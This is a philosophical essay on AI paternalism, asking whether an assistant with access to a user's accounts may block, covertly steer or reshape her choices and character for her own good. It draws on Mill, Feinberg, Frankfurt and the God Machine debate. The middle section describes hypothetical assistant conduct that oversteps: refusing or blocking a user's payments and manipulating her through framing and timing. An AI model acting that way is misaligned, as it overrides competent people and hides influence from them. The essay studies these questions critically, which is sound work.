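# May an AI Override a Person's Flawed Values for That Person's Own Good?

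## What does it mean for an AI to override someone's values?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without that person's agreement, for that person's own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, and doctors do when they keep a grim diagnosis from a patient who would want to know. Philosophers have argued over when such interference is right since at least John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An AI assistant could also interfere in this way. It may hold years of a person's messages, purchases and plans, and researchers already build systems that infer motives from such records. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes one that infers users' motivations from their unstructured interactions and then generates actions to suit them.

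An AI might detect that a person's own character stands in the way of what they want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, asks when an AI may constrain, redirect or resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and what should happen if its assessment contradicts what the person actually prefers. To override someone is to block, replace or alter their choice or character without their agreement at the time.

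Mara, an invented example, is a competent adult who has told her AI assistant that she wants to buy a house. The assistant can see her bank accounts and make payments for her. She keeps lending money to friends, knowing that they seldom repay it, and she still can't afford a house.

### Programming without a programmer

People sometimes call traits like Mara's generosity or another person's fear of debt their "internal programming". A plainer word is "disposition", meaning a lasting tendency to want, feel, judge or act in a certain way. The metaphor is partly right, since dispositions mostly operate without deliberation and upbringing instils many of them before a child can judge them. But an engineer can call a line of code a bug because someone meant the software to do something else. Nobody designed Mara, so her generosity can't be an error in that sense.

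The metaphor also wrongly suggests a user who is separate from the program and could replace it with a better one. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argued that a person can reject some of her ends and principles only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she set all of them aside at once, she would have no point of view to judge from, and Watson thought she would lose her identity as an agent.

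"Programming" also lumps together beliefs, goals, habits and values, which go wrong in different ways. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Mara's expectation that a particular friend will repay her by June, and evidence can count against it. A goal is something she aims to bring about, such as owning a house. A habit is a tendency that repetition has made automatic, such as saying yes before she has looked at her balance. A value, unlike a passing want, is something she treats as worth pursuing or honouring across many situations. Loyalty to friends is a value, and she can't complete it as she could a house purchase.

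A person can want something without seeing any value in it. Watson's squash player, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing of worth in doing it. Watson also describes a person who was brought up to think divorce is always wrong, and who still recoils from it after concluding that nothing justifies keeping the marriage going. He identified a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life, though he admitted that most people have nothing so coherent. He also thought it would be hard to tell valuing from wanting by behaviour alone, which is a problem for software that learns from records. Mara's payments, for example, show that she lends money, but not whether she does it out of loyalty or because she dreads saying no.

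### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. One of his examples is an unwilling addict who has an irresistible craving for a drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the wish to abstain to govern what he does. The addict always gives in to the craving, but Frankfurt holds that he can sensibly describe it as a force other than his own, because he has taken sides against it.

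A second man, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which one wins. He can be clever about getting the drug, but he has no concern about whether his desires are worth having. The willing addict, by contrast, is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

It matters that the person wants the desire to prevail, not merely to have it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. He reserved the term "second-order volition" for wanting a desire to be the one that moves you.

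A person endorses a desire or disposition if, on reflection, they approve of having it. The willing addict endorses his craving, unlike the unwilling addict. Mara could resemble either of them and still make the same loans. She might lie awake after each one, wishing she were able to refuse, or she might be glad to be the person her friends turn to and be alarmed to find the impulse weakening.

Watson doubted that second-order desires deserve this special standing. A second-order desire is one more desire, he argued, and a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. Frankfurt had tried to answer this objection in advance by claiming that once someone identifies decisively with a desire, no further question remains at a higher level, but Watson found that answer arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003)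 describes two further problems. People have traits that are plainly their own but that they do not fully approve of. Oppression or manipulation can also distort a person's reflective judgments as thoroughly as the desires beneath them, so some philosophers add a condition about how the endorsement came about. Whether a lack of endorsement makes a disposition a flaw is a further question.

### Autonomy, capacity and paternalism

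Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually require two things for it: competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires and values a person acts on are really hers. Freedom, by contrast, concerns the ability to act on one's desires, whatever their origin. Most adults have basic autonomy. Its requirements have to be undemanding because it serves as a barrier to unchecked paternalism. A person can also be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area, as a smoker who cannot stop lacks it over cigarettes. Even the Mara who cannot say no to friends governs the rest of her life.

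Capacity is the narrower ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity to make a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to make it at the time. She is unable to make it if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, and she counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. Nothing in Mara's story comes close to showing that she lacks capacity. When someone does lack it, anyone deciding for her must still consider her past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision.

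The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism by three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the one interfering does so only because he believes it will benefit her. Someone who doesn't know about the interference has not consented to it, even if she never objected, so secret interference can qualify.

London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence*, their formal account of how AI can benefit people, that the condition about motive separates paternalism from exploitation. Suppose the bank that supplies Mara's assistant earns more when she leaves her savings untouched, and stops her loans for that reason. She would see the same failed payment, but the bank would be exploiting her.

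Soft paternalism confines interference to people who are misinformed or lack capacity. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If he and a bystander share no language, the bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger. Once it is clear that he knows and still means to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him go. A hard paternalist may stop him even then, and so accepts that overruling a competent person is sometimes right.

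Weak paternalists interfere only with means that would defeat the person's own ends, while strong paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. On the weak view, we may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Stopping Mara's loan because she has wrongly heard that a friend is in hospital corrects a mistake of fact. Stopping it because she cares too much about friends and too little about houses is strong paternalism, and because she is competent, it is also hard paternalism.

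In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe further divides mistakes about value into two kinds. Mara's present judgment might be wrong by a standard within her own outlook, including that of her "true" or ideal self, or wrong only by a standard outside it.

### What Mara's assistant could do

An assistant that classes Mara's lending as a flaw has several responses open to it, here from mild to severe.

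| Step | What the assistant does | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows her what friends have repaid and what the loans do to her house plan | Her information |
| Argue | Makes a case for lending less | Her information, including the reasons she considers |
| Change a default | Moves part of each salary into a house fund unless she opts out | Her options, by rearranging them |
| Refuse to help | Declines to send a loan that she can still send herself | Her options, by closing one route |
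| Block a transfer | Stops a payment that she has ordered | Her choice |
| Steer her covertly | Words and times its messages so that she lends less without knowing why | Her choice, through information it secretly arranges |
| Alter the trait | Works on her until the generosity is gone | Her disposition |

The order reflects how deeply each interference intrudes on her, which does not always match how much it harms her. A covert hint about a trivial sum may harm her less than a blocked payment towards a friend's rent.

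Informing Mara and arguing with her leave the decision to her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes even milder assistant behaviour, such as asking users what matters most to them or telling them that the choice is theirs. But information can also contain a judgment. *Behavior Latticing* warns that AI outputs often have an authoritative tone that masks subjective judgments. If the assistant tells Mara that she lends because she fears rejection, she may mistake a guess for a fact.

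Changing a default is what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, because it alters behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Opt-out pension schemes raise saving because people tend to stay with whatever is already in place. Critics object that such schemes exploit a weakness in reasoning, even for good ends. But nudges don't seem to require secrecy. In a study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default kept its effect after people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually influence decisions. If Mara knows about the house fund and can cancel it with a tap, the assistant has not overridden her.

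However, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, argues that having the final say over an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. Mara might approve a savings plan in January and find in June that it has been moving money in ways she never considered.

Refusing to help is a borderline case. If Mara can still pay her friend through her banking app, the assistant has only withheld its help. But refusing has the same effect as blocking the payment when she has no other way to pay.

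Blocking the transfer is a clear override, and London and Heidari set out when such an act could be defensible. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend drags him off by the hand. They require that the friend knows what the man would choose if well informed, that the man doesn't know some fact that would change his choice, that there is no way to tell him in time, and that the remedy leaves him no worse off than the mistake would. Blocking Mara's ordinary loans would fail this test, because she knows the facts and the assistant has plenty of time to talk to her. Blocking a payment that is about to go to a fraudster posing as her friend, when nobody can reach her, might pass. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, since whoever interferes will often misjudge what the other person values.

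People sometimes set up blocks for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages while drunk. The instruction to enforce such a block is a self-binding directive, meaning an instruction to disregard one's own later refusal in specified circumstances. Enforcing it still overrides the person at the time, but it follows her own earlier instruction.

Covert steering is more severe than blocking because people can't object to pressure they don't notice. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of human-like AI, describes "stealth influence" that needs no false statements and works through framing, sequence and warmth. The assistant presents one option as the caring one and gently repeats it until it feels like the user's own idea. Frankfurt observed that taking away someone's freedom of action need not undermine the freedom of their will. If the assistant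 blocks Mara from lending, she still wants to lend, knows that she does, and can argue with the assistant or call the bank.

Outright lies told for a person's own good also belong at this level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a workable criterion for subtler influence: a nudge limits autonomy if, on learning of it, the person would reject it and it would then stop working.

Altering the trait leaves Mara's accounts and options as they were, but she would save because she had come to prefer saving. If she had asked for help in becoming more careful with money, as people often ask friends and therapists, this would not be an override. Without her agreement, the assistant has satisfied her by changing what satisfies her. *Morality as Fixed Computation* notes that people do not ordinarily ask to be modified so that they strongly want something easy to provide. Frankfurt allowed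 that another person might deliberately cause a willing addict's craving and that the addict could still be fully responsible for taking the drug. If the assistant removed Mara's generosity, she might endorse her new thrift as sincerely as the addict endorses his craving, and the assistant would have partly caused her approval.

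## Do people have a right to choose their own dispositions, even flawed ones?

Suppose Mara's assistant is right that her generosity keeps her from buying a house. Many people would still object if it set about changing her, because they think her character is hers to keep or to mend. Their objection amounts to an argument in four steps, the last of which follows from the others:

1. Competent people have authority over self-regarding matters, meaning those that mainly affect themselves.
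2. A person's dispositions are a self-regarding matter.
3. The authority does not depend on using it well.
4. So others, however wise, may advise a competent person about her dispositions but may not override her.

The argument leaves open whether Mara's generosity is a flaw. It concerns who may decide what to do about it if it is.

### Authority over one's own life

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person with a sovereign state in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), lectures he later reused in his book *Harm to Self*. Nobody grants a sovereign state its authority, whereas a government can grant a region home rule and take it back. Feinberg thought competent adults likewise have authority over their own lives that nobody granted them. On his view, a person's consent is both necessary and sufficient within her own domain. A surgeon may not sterilise her without it,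 and if she wants the operation and a surgeon is willing to perform it, the state may not forbid it as unwise.

Feinberg drew the boundary of this domain roughly where Mill had, between choices that mainly affect the chooser and choices that directly affect others. One of his examples is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and rises fresh for work. The drinking wastes his talents, saddens the colleagues who like him and sets a bad example to anyone who knows of it, but Feinberg judged these effects too indirect to make the habit anyone else's business. He added that it would be preposterous for one country to intervene by force in another because the other was neglecting its own culture.

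Feinberg was mainly concerned with what the criminal law may forbid, but Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a right of sovereignty would bind private individuals too. It would forbid a man to stop his brother from jumping off a roof if the brother's choice to die was voluntary enough. Arneson finds such results hard to believe, but anyone who accepts the right has to apply it to assistants like Mara's as well as to governments.

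In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that human choice does not deserve this much deference, because people keep making the same mistakes, and educating or urging them does little to stop it. She would have governments ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants shrink their portions, require people to save more and limit their debt. These laws are meant to serve goals people already have. A smoking ban, for example, would help the many smokers who want long, healthy lives and wish they had never started.

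This is a serious problem for anyone whose reason for respecting choices is that people usually choose well. Feinberg's view did not rest on that, but he then needed another reason to respect self-defeating choices. He answered that the life at risk belongs only to the person who risks it. A reader who finds that answer empty will side with Conly. Her argument applies more easily to some dispositions than to others. A smoker who wishes she had never started sees no value in the habit. But if Mara values loyalty to her friends, her lending serves one of her ends while defeating another, and evidence about human error can't settle which should take priority.

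Arneson objects to treating the right as absolute. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts and a theocracy that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but they frustrate a person's interest in running her life to very different degrees. Feinberg held that even a small interference violates her sovereignty, just as a single foreign fishing boat infringes a country's territorial waters as truly as a squadron of jets over its capital infringes its airspace. He suggested that anyone troubled by this conclusion about seat belts should draw the boundary more tightly, around the critical decisions of a life, and protect those absolutely. Arneson replies that the benefit to a person can sometimes be enormous and the interference tiny, and that insisting on the right even then is fanaticism.

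I think Arneson is right about such cases, but they give us reason to weaken the right rather than reject it. He calls a right weak if sufficiently strong reasons can outweigh it. Mara's case involves nothing as grave as a death, so a weak right would protect her almost as well as an absolute one.

### Is a person's character her own business?

Feinberg lists "what skills and virtues to cultivate" among the most basic decisions in a life, alongside career, marriage and religion. Mill had gone further in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where he complained that people readily grant that our opinions should be our own but will not grant it of our desires and impulses. He held that a person whose desires do not express her own nature, as her own cultivation has developed it, has no more character than a steam engine. He also rejected the comparison behind the phrase "internal programming",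 writing that human nature "is not a machine to be built after a model" but is more like a tree that has to grow from its own inward forces.

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel made a narrower claim. They observed that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only in fragments, and they proposed a human right to mental self-determination to fill the gap. They were proposing a legal reform, but the underlying moral claim does not depend on legislation. An assistant that wears away Mara's generosity with well-timed messages never touches her body or bank account, but she could still complain that it had interfered with something of hers.

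The obvious difficulty is that Mara did not choose to be generous. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, compare people with characters in a role-playing game, some of whom start with preset attributes. They argue that other people and technologies engineer our desires and capabilities more than we usually realize. If parents, schools and advertisers have already shaped Mara, one more influence, and a benevolent one, may seem to take nothing from her.

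But authority over something does not usually depend on having chosen it. Feinberg noted that hardly anyone doubts that Peru is sovereign, though no single account, such as contract or conquest, explains where national sovereignty comes from. Mill's test also concerns what a person has made of a desire rather than where it came from. Mara may have learned generosity from her mother and then spent twenty years deciding when to give and to whom.

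The objection would also permit too much. If earlier shaping left Mara with no claim over her character, an advertiser could remake her as freely as a kind assistant could. Frischmann and Selinger instead conclude that because built environments shape people so deeply, designers should leave room in them for people to develop in different ways, which they call freedom from engineered determinism. Upbringing also differs from remaking an adult, since a child cannot yet decide for herself. Feinberg held that parents should keep a child's main options open until she can. A defender of the second premise does have to accept the awkward consequence that if covertly altering someone's mind is wrong, some ordinary advertising is wrong for the same reason.

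Traits also affect other people. Mara's friends pay their rent with her loans, and a bad-tempered man frightens his family. Mill's answer to such cases was to restrict conduct rather than traits. He thought drunkenness alone was no ground for punishment, but that a policeman who drank on duty had earned one. On this approach, the family may demand that the man stop shouting, but they get no say over his temperament. The approach fails if he cannot control himself, because changing his temperament may then be the only way to stop the shouting, and the second premise does not cover him.

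His case does not support paternalism, however. Anyone who restrains him does so to protect his family, and would need to show that his family is in danger. An assistant that acts for Mara's own good cannot use that justification. If it did count the effects on others, it would have to include the friends who kept their homes.

### A right to be wrong

Feinberg defended the third premise by asking readers to imagine being stopped for their own good. Someone who had chosen badly because of a factual mistake would be glad of the correction. Someone who disagreed with the interferer about what was good for him, or about which risks were worth taking, would not want another person's "better values" to replace his own. A third person might knowingly choose what was bad for him to help a friend or a cause, as Mara perhaps does. Feinberg concluded that the idea of self-rule begins to break down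 without a right to err.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended the view that people can have a right to do what is morally wrong in his article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). Wright's thesis on the article, *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (2009), lists Waldron's examples: a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, an athlete who competes in a racially segregated event, and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. In each case, an observer can judge both that the act is wrong and that nobody may prevent it.

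Waldron explained this by the generality of rights. We defend a right to make a certain range of decisions, rather than a specific right to be mean with lottery winnings, because those decisions matter to a person's integrity and self-definition. The range inevitably includes some bad decisions. As Muñoz summarises the point in *The Right to Do Wrong*, rights would not truly protect our autonomy if they covered only choices like chocolate or vanilla ice cream.

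A right of this kind does not protect anyone from criticism. In Muñoz's example, a person told to get a flu jab replies that she may do as she likes with her body. She may be correct, but her reply doesn't address whether she should get the jab. Mara would make the same mistake if she responded to her assistant's figures on unpaid loans by asserting her rights.

Critics doubt that autonomy requires so much. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that people can make morally significant choices and develop their characters when choosing only among permissible acts, as long as some are better than others. They can also define themselves by choosing between morally neutral options that differ enough in other ways. A person who may choose between giving a little and giving a great deal can become generous, even if she has no right to give nothing.

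*Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, which answers earlier critics, holds that people need some protected freedom to violate their own duties in order to make themselves into moral agents. This is close to the "freedom to fall" that the bioethicist John Harris defends. The paper concedes that some of the critics' objections may make such rights rarer and less weighty. The argument about dispositions can survive that concession. Course notes from Pomona College distinguish two claims in Waldron's article, that there can be a right to do wrong and that the nature of rights means there must be one, and the third premise needs only the first. It may need even less, because Mara's lending is imprudent at worst, and a right that covers some wrongdoing can hardly exclude all imprudence.

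Arneson gives a harder case, the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job he badly wanted, or perhaps a rabbit he hoped to adopt, and wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. He is competent and knows he would get over it. On Feinberg's view, nobody may stop him by force. Arneson thinks this is absurd and proposes that people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, which others may enforce in extreme cases.

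He also thinks that opposition to paternalism serves people who are already good at choosing. They lose little when nobody protects them from their mistakes, while bad choosers, who tend to be worse off anyway, lose a lot. An AI assistant would make this complaint more pressing because it could leave careful people alone and step in only for careless ones, whereas a law has to treat both alike.

Tom's case does count against an absolute right, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary flaws. Mara satisfies Arneson's duty, which requires living in a way that benefits oneself or others, because her loans benefit others. He also accepts that it would be wrong to coerce people whose lives fall somewhat short of the standard, even where coercion would work. The bad choosers' disadvantage is a strong reason to offer them better information and help. It is a reason to overrule them only if the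 gain outweighs what they lose by having someone else decide, and Arneson himself counts autonomy as a key part of a good life.

Some flaws impair the deliberation that entitles a choice to protection. Feinberg protects choices only if they are voluntary enough, and he counts hasty or emotional choices as less voluntary. Arneson imagines a man who races his car on a windy, foggy road because he is impetuous, and who is happy to be that way. His choice expresses his character, yet Feinberg's test might let others overrule it. But overruling the act doesn't require overruling the disposition, because the man may have thought carefully about whether he wants to be impetuous and decided that he does. An assistant could then have grounds to stop him from driving tonight but no grounds to make him a more cautious person.

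### Advising and overriding

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2000 article that a paternalist wrongs another person by substituting her own judgment for theirs, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because she thinks her judgment is better. In Shiffrin's view, this insults the person even if it does them no harm. An adviser may also think she knows better, but she leaves the decision to the other person.

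On Shiffrin's account, an override wrongs a person by insulting them, even if the interferer's judgment really is better. A beginner at chess has no reason to resent a stronger player's corrections, but she would have reason to resent the stronger player moving her pieces. A financial adviser's expertise gives her clients a reason to listen to her, but she still has to follow their instructions. Shiffrin's account leaves open how much the insult weighs against a serious loss.

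### Keeping a trait, changing it and getting help

People who defend a right over one's own character often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is a right to keep a trait, which means others may not remove it. The second is a right to change a trait, which means others may not prevent the change. The third is a right to receive help in changing a trait, which would oblige somebody to provide the means.

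The strongest support for a right to keep a trait comes from Feinberg's lectures. He objects to changing, without a person's consent, what she is able to choose, even when the change would give her more options. If an assistant cured Mara of a dread of saying no without her agreement, he would count it as a violation even though it might make her freer.

The right to change one's dispositions follows from the same authority. Feinberg held that a person may consent, voluntarily and with full information, to treatment that permanently closes some options, because she may trade freedom for things she values more. Mara could give up her generosity, and nobody could forbid it on the ground that it would make her a worse or unhappier person.

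Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tested this idea in "Devil's Offers", a December 2008 blog essay. He discussed John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines edit people's minds on request and the law forbids no peaceful act. In that world, an adult can destroy his own judgment in one rash moment, and nobody may repair him against his will. Yudkowsky objected that such a world demands unbroken self-control for life. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted, it is questionable whether a superintelligence helps people by offering them temptations they would never meet on their own.

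Yudkowsky's remedy was to let people make dangerous changes only by their own efforts. Someone who wanted to rewire her brain would first have to learn the neuroscience, and by then she might know enough to decide against it. He distinguished between forbidding people to use powers they had developed themselves and giving them powers they hadn't earned, and he placed a market in such powers somewhere between the two. His proposal thus largely preserves people's right to change themselves but denies them a right to help in doing so.

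Readers of the essay pointed out that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to put it right, and that technical skill is weak evidence of good judgment. The rule would also favour clever people over foolish ones, much as Arneson says opposition to paternalism does. One reader suggested copying the way computers handle a new screen resolution, which reverts after a few seconds unless the user confirms it. That works for screens because a bad setting doesn't affect the user's ability to see that it is bad. But an edit that changed what a person wanted might lead her to confirm it.

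On Feinberg's view, these edits may not be banned merely because people will regret them. A person can regret a choice without wishing that someone had forced him not to make it. But Feinberg distinguishes forbidding a choice from declining to help with it. Courts will not enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery, and he argues that they are only withholding a service, since she remains free to live as the other person's servant. Likewise, a surgeon may decline to perform an operation that the state may not outlaw. An AI company may also refuse to sell mind edits, as long as customers can go elsewhere. If one system controlled every means of changing oneself, its refusal would amount to a ban.

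Yudkowsky was ready to accept refusals even from a system that powerful, provided it was benevolent. Nobody calls gravity a tyrant, he wrote, for failing to ask whether we would like to float off into space. Unlike gravity, though, a system that withholds an option because we would misuse it has made a judgment about us and what is good for us, so Shiffrin's complaint applies to it.

### What if the interferer is reliably right?

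Mill thought the strongest argument against interfering with purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. He wrote that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An assistant with years of Mara's messages and payments would reduce that advantage, and one that judged her interests better than she did would eliminate it.

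Mill also had an argument that applies even when others would choose well for us. Our faculties grow only through use, and choosing uses all of them. He granted that a person might be "guided in some good path" without exercising any, but asked what her comparative worth as a human being would then be. In "The Whispering Earring", a short story by squid314 (2012), an earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than her own ideas, and she prospers while her brain wastes away. One reader asked why it should matter who is living the successful life. squid314 replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, take over their goals and live much the same life, only better. Anyone who would refuse cares about something besides how well the life goes.

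Feinberg distinguished four views of how a person's right to decide for herself relates to her own good. The right may matter only because using it usually does her good, which is how he mostly read Mill. It may coincide with her good in every case, so that interference always does her more harm than good, but Feinberg thought nobody could show this. It may be as basic as her good and prevail when the two conflict, which was his own view. Or the two may be equally basic with neither always prevailing, so that we have to balance them.

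Wright's reconstruction of Waldron is another view that depends on our tendency to make mistakes. Wright asks why, if rights exist to serve autonomy, we shouldn't check in each case whether a choice serves it. The answer is that we are fallible and biased, so we do better by following general rights than by judging case by case. A judge without those failings would not need the general rule.

Wright also offers the defence that any restriction on a person must be justifiable to her, so others may not restrict a harmless act for being wrong unless she knows that it is wrong. Applied to imprudence, this would protect Mara if she thought her loans worthwhile, however well informed her assistant was, but not if she agreed that they were foolish and made them anyway.

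| Why others may not override her | Source | If the interferer is reliably right |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders usually misjudge her good | Mill | The reason disappears |
| General rights beat fallible case-by-case judgments | Wright, on Waldron | The reason disappears |
| Choosing develops her faculties | Mill | It remains, but a good judge could weigh the loss |
| Her authority counts for something alongside her good | The balancing view, which Feinberg described but did not hold | It remains, but others outweigh it more often |
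| Interference must be justifiable to her | Wright | It remains until she knows that she is going wrong |
| Her life belongs to her | Feinberg | It remains |
| Substituting one's judgment for hers insults her | Shiffrin | It remains |

Reliability matters less than the table may suggest, because a reliable assistant can usually explain itself. If Mara has a fact wrong, the assistant can tell her. If she agrees with it but can't stop herself, she can ask it to block the loans, and a self-binding directive would make the block her own choice. If she has heard and understood the whole argument and still prefers to lend, she and the assistant disagree about what matters, and its record on facts and forecasts does not show that it is right about that. But an assistant that interferes could also be right about values, and then only the table's other reasons would count against interfering.

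An interferer with superior judgment could also be tempted to raise the standard for competence. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill excluded from his principle of liberty people who still need the care of others, along with whole societies that he called backward, measuring them against his own. He thought despotism over those societies was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. An AI that measured human adults against itself could exclude all of them in the same way, so the first premise needs a threshold for competence that does not rise with the judge's ability. Mara is competent because she can understand and weigh the decision to lend, even if an AI could weigh it better.

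She also could not tell on her own whether her assistant was reliably right. She would have to rely on its record or on the word of the company that built it. The people who compile such records and give such assurances make mistakes and have interests of their own, so Mill's argument from error applies to them even if it no longer applies to the assistant.

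## What is lost if a machine stops people from choosing badly?

Mill's argument from error would lose its force against an interferer that could read people's intentions directly. Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined such an interferer in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* to ask what would still be wrong with its interference.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson imagine a self-teaching computer in 2050, the God Machine, that monitors every human being's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone intends to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine intervenes and the would-be murderer "changes his mind". It ignores minor lies and infidelity, and acts only when the harm to a sentient being would cross a threshold. It rarely has to act, because biomedical treatments and other methods have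 made people so altruistic and fair-minded that they hardly ever choose to do wrong.

In a restatement, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) name murder, torture and rape as acts the machine prevents and petty larceny as one it does not. They draw the line there because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. They admit that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law and risk punishment, but nobody can commit murder while the machine is running.

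The God Machine story belongs to a wider debate about moral bioenhancement, the use of biological means to make people more moral. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) argued that human beings can now wipe out life on Earth and that moral education alone will probably not stop them. Persson and Savulescu wanted researchers to look for biological means that might help. *The duty to be morally enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes these as drugs, or neurological or genetic changes, that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. The God Machine is not moral bioenhancement, since it stops wrongdoers without improving their motives. Savulescu told Protopapadakis (2018), in *"Ethical Minefields" and the Voice of Common Sense*, that he had never advocated building it. He meant it to show that freedom is one value among several and that some loss of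 it can be worth accepting.

### The freedom to fall

John Harris started this part of the debate with *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He took his objection to moral bioenhancement from *Paradise Lost*, where Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that God could not have made falling impossible and still left us free. Without the freedom to fall, doing good is not a choice, and there is "no virtue in doing what you must". Harris still supported moral improvement through upbringing, education and wide reading, and he thought that prejudices such as racism probably rest on false beliefs, which argument can correct.

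The objection combines claims about freedom, virtue and learning, and someone could accept one without the others. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh tries to separate the claims about freedom and virtue in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017). He points out that Harris sometimes means the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose it. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, aversion therapy makes the violent Alex too sick to carry out any violent intention he begins to form. Pugh counts this as a loss of freedom of action, because Alex may still want to hurt people. A treatment that changed his feelings so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of choice, which is mostly what the God Machine does. Similarly, blocking Mara's loans limits her freedom of action, while wearing away her generosity limits her freedom of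 choice. Harris values the two freedoms together, because he thinks decisions are barren if they can't lead to action.

His claim about virtue is harder to pin down, because he also insists that he is talking about liberty, not praise or the state of anyone's soul. Pugh interprets the claim through Aristotle, who held that a flourishing life requires exercising a good character as well as having one. The God Machine prevents every murder, so a person who decides against murder makes no difference to whether the would-be victim lives. On this reading, she keeps her good character but loses the power to make things turn out better by acting on it.

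Pugh doubts that this saves the objection. A person may be responsible for an act as long as she is its author, even if the machine guaranteed the outcome. Serious wrongs also deprive their victims of friends, health and other things that a flourishing life needs, so preventing them might protect more flourishing than it takes away.

Harris also claimed that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that nothing they could realistically learn from murder or torture would be worth the harm to the victims. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

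This reply works only because the machine leaves small wrongs alone. An assistant that corrected Mara's imprudence would take away the small mistakes that people learn from. When friends don't repay her loans, she learns which of them to trust and how much she minds losing the money.

### The mechanism that never fires

Savulescu and Persson borrowed their argument about freedom from Harry Frankfurt. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. In his main example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black can make him do it but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise,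 but Frankfurt thought he was still responsible because Black played no part in what he did.

Persson and Savulescu replace Black with a "freaky mechanism" in a person's brain that would irresistibly make her decide to do right if she were about to decide to do wrong. If she weighs the reasons and decides to do right on her own, the mechanism does nothing. Persson and Savulescu conclude that she then deserves the same praise as someone without the mechanism who makes the same decision for the same reasons. They hold that responsibility depends on what actually led to the decision, not on what would have happened if she had wavered. They grant that she isn't free to decide wrongly. The God Machine in effect gives everyone such a mechanism.

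Harris compared her to someone who doesn't know that the room she is in is locked, and who is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that this person can't leave, but say that she stays freely, because the lock has no effect on her thinking. They then imagine that she doesn't know whether the door is locked and could check, but doesn't bother because she wants to stay anyway. They argue that it would be peculiar if whether she stays freely depended on a fact that she freely chose not to find out.

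Harris also accused them of refuting the maxim that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. They reply that they claim only that she may have a duty to stay, which she can do.

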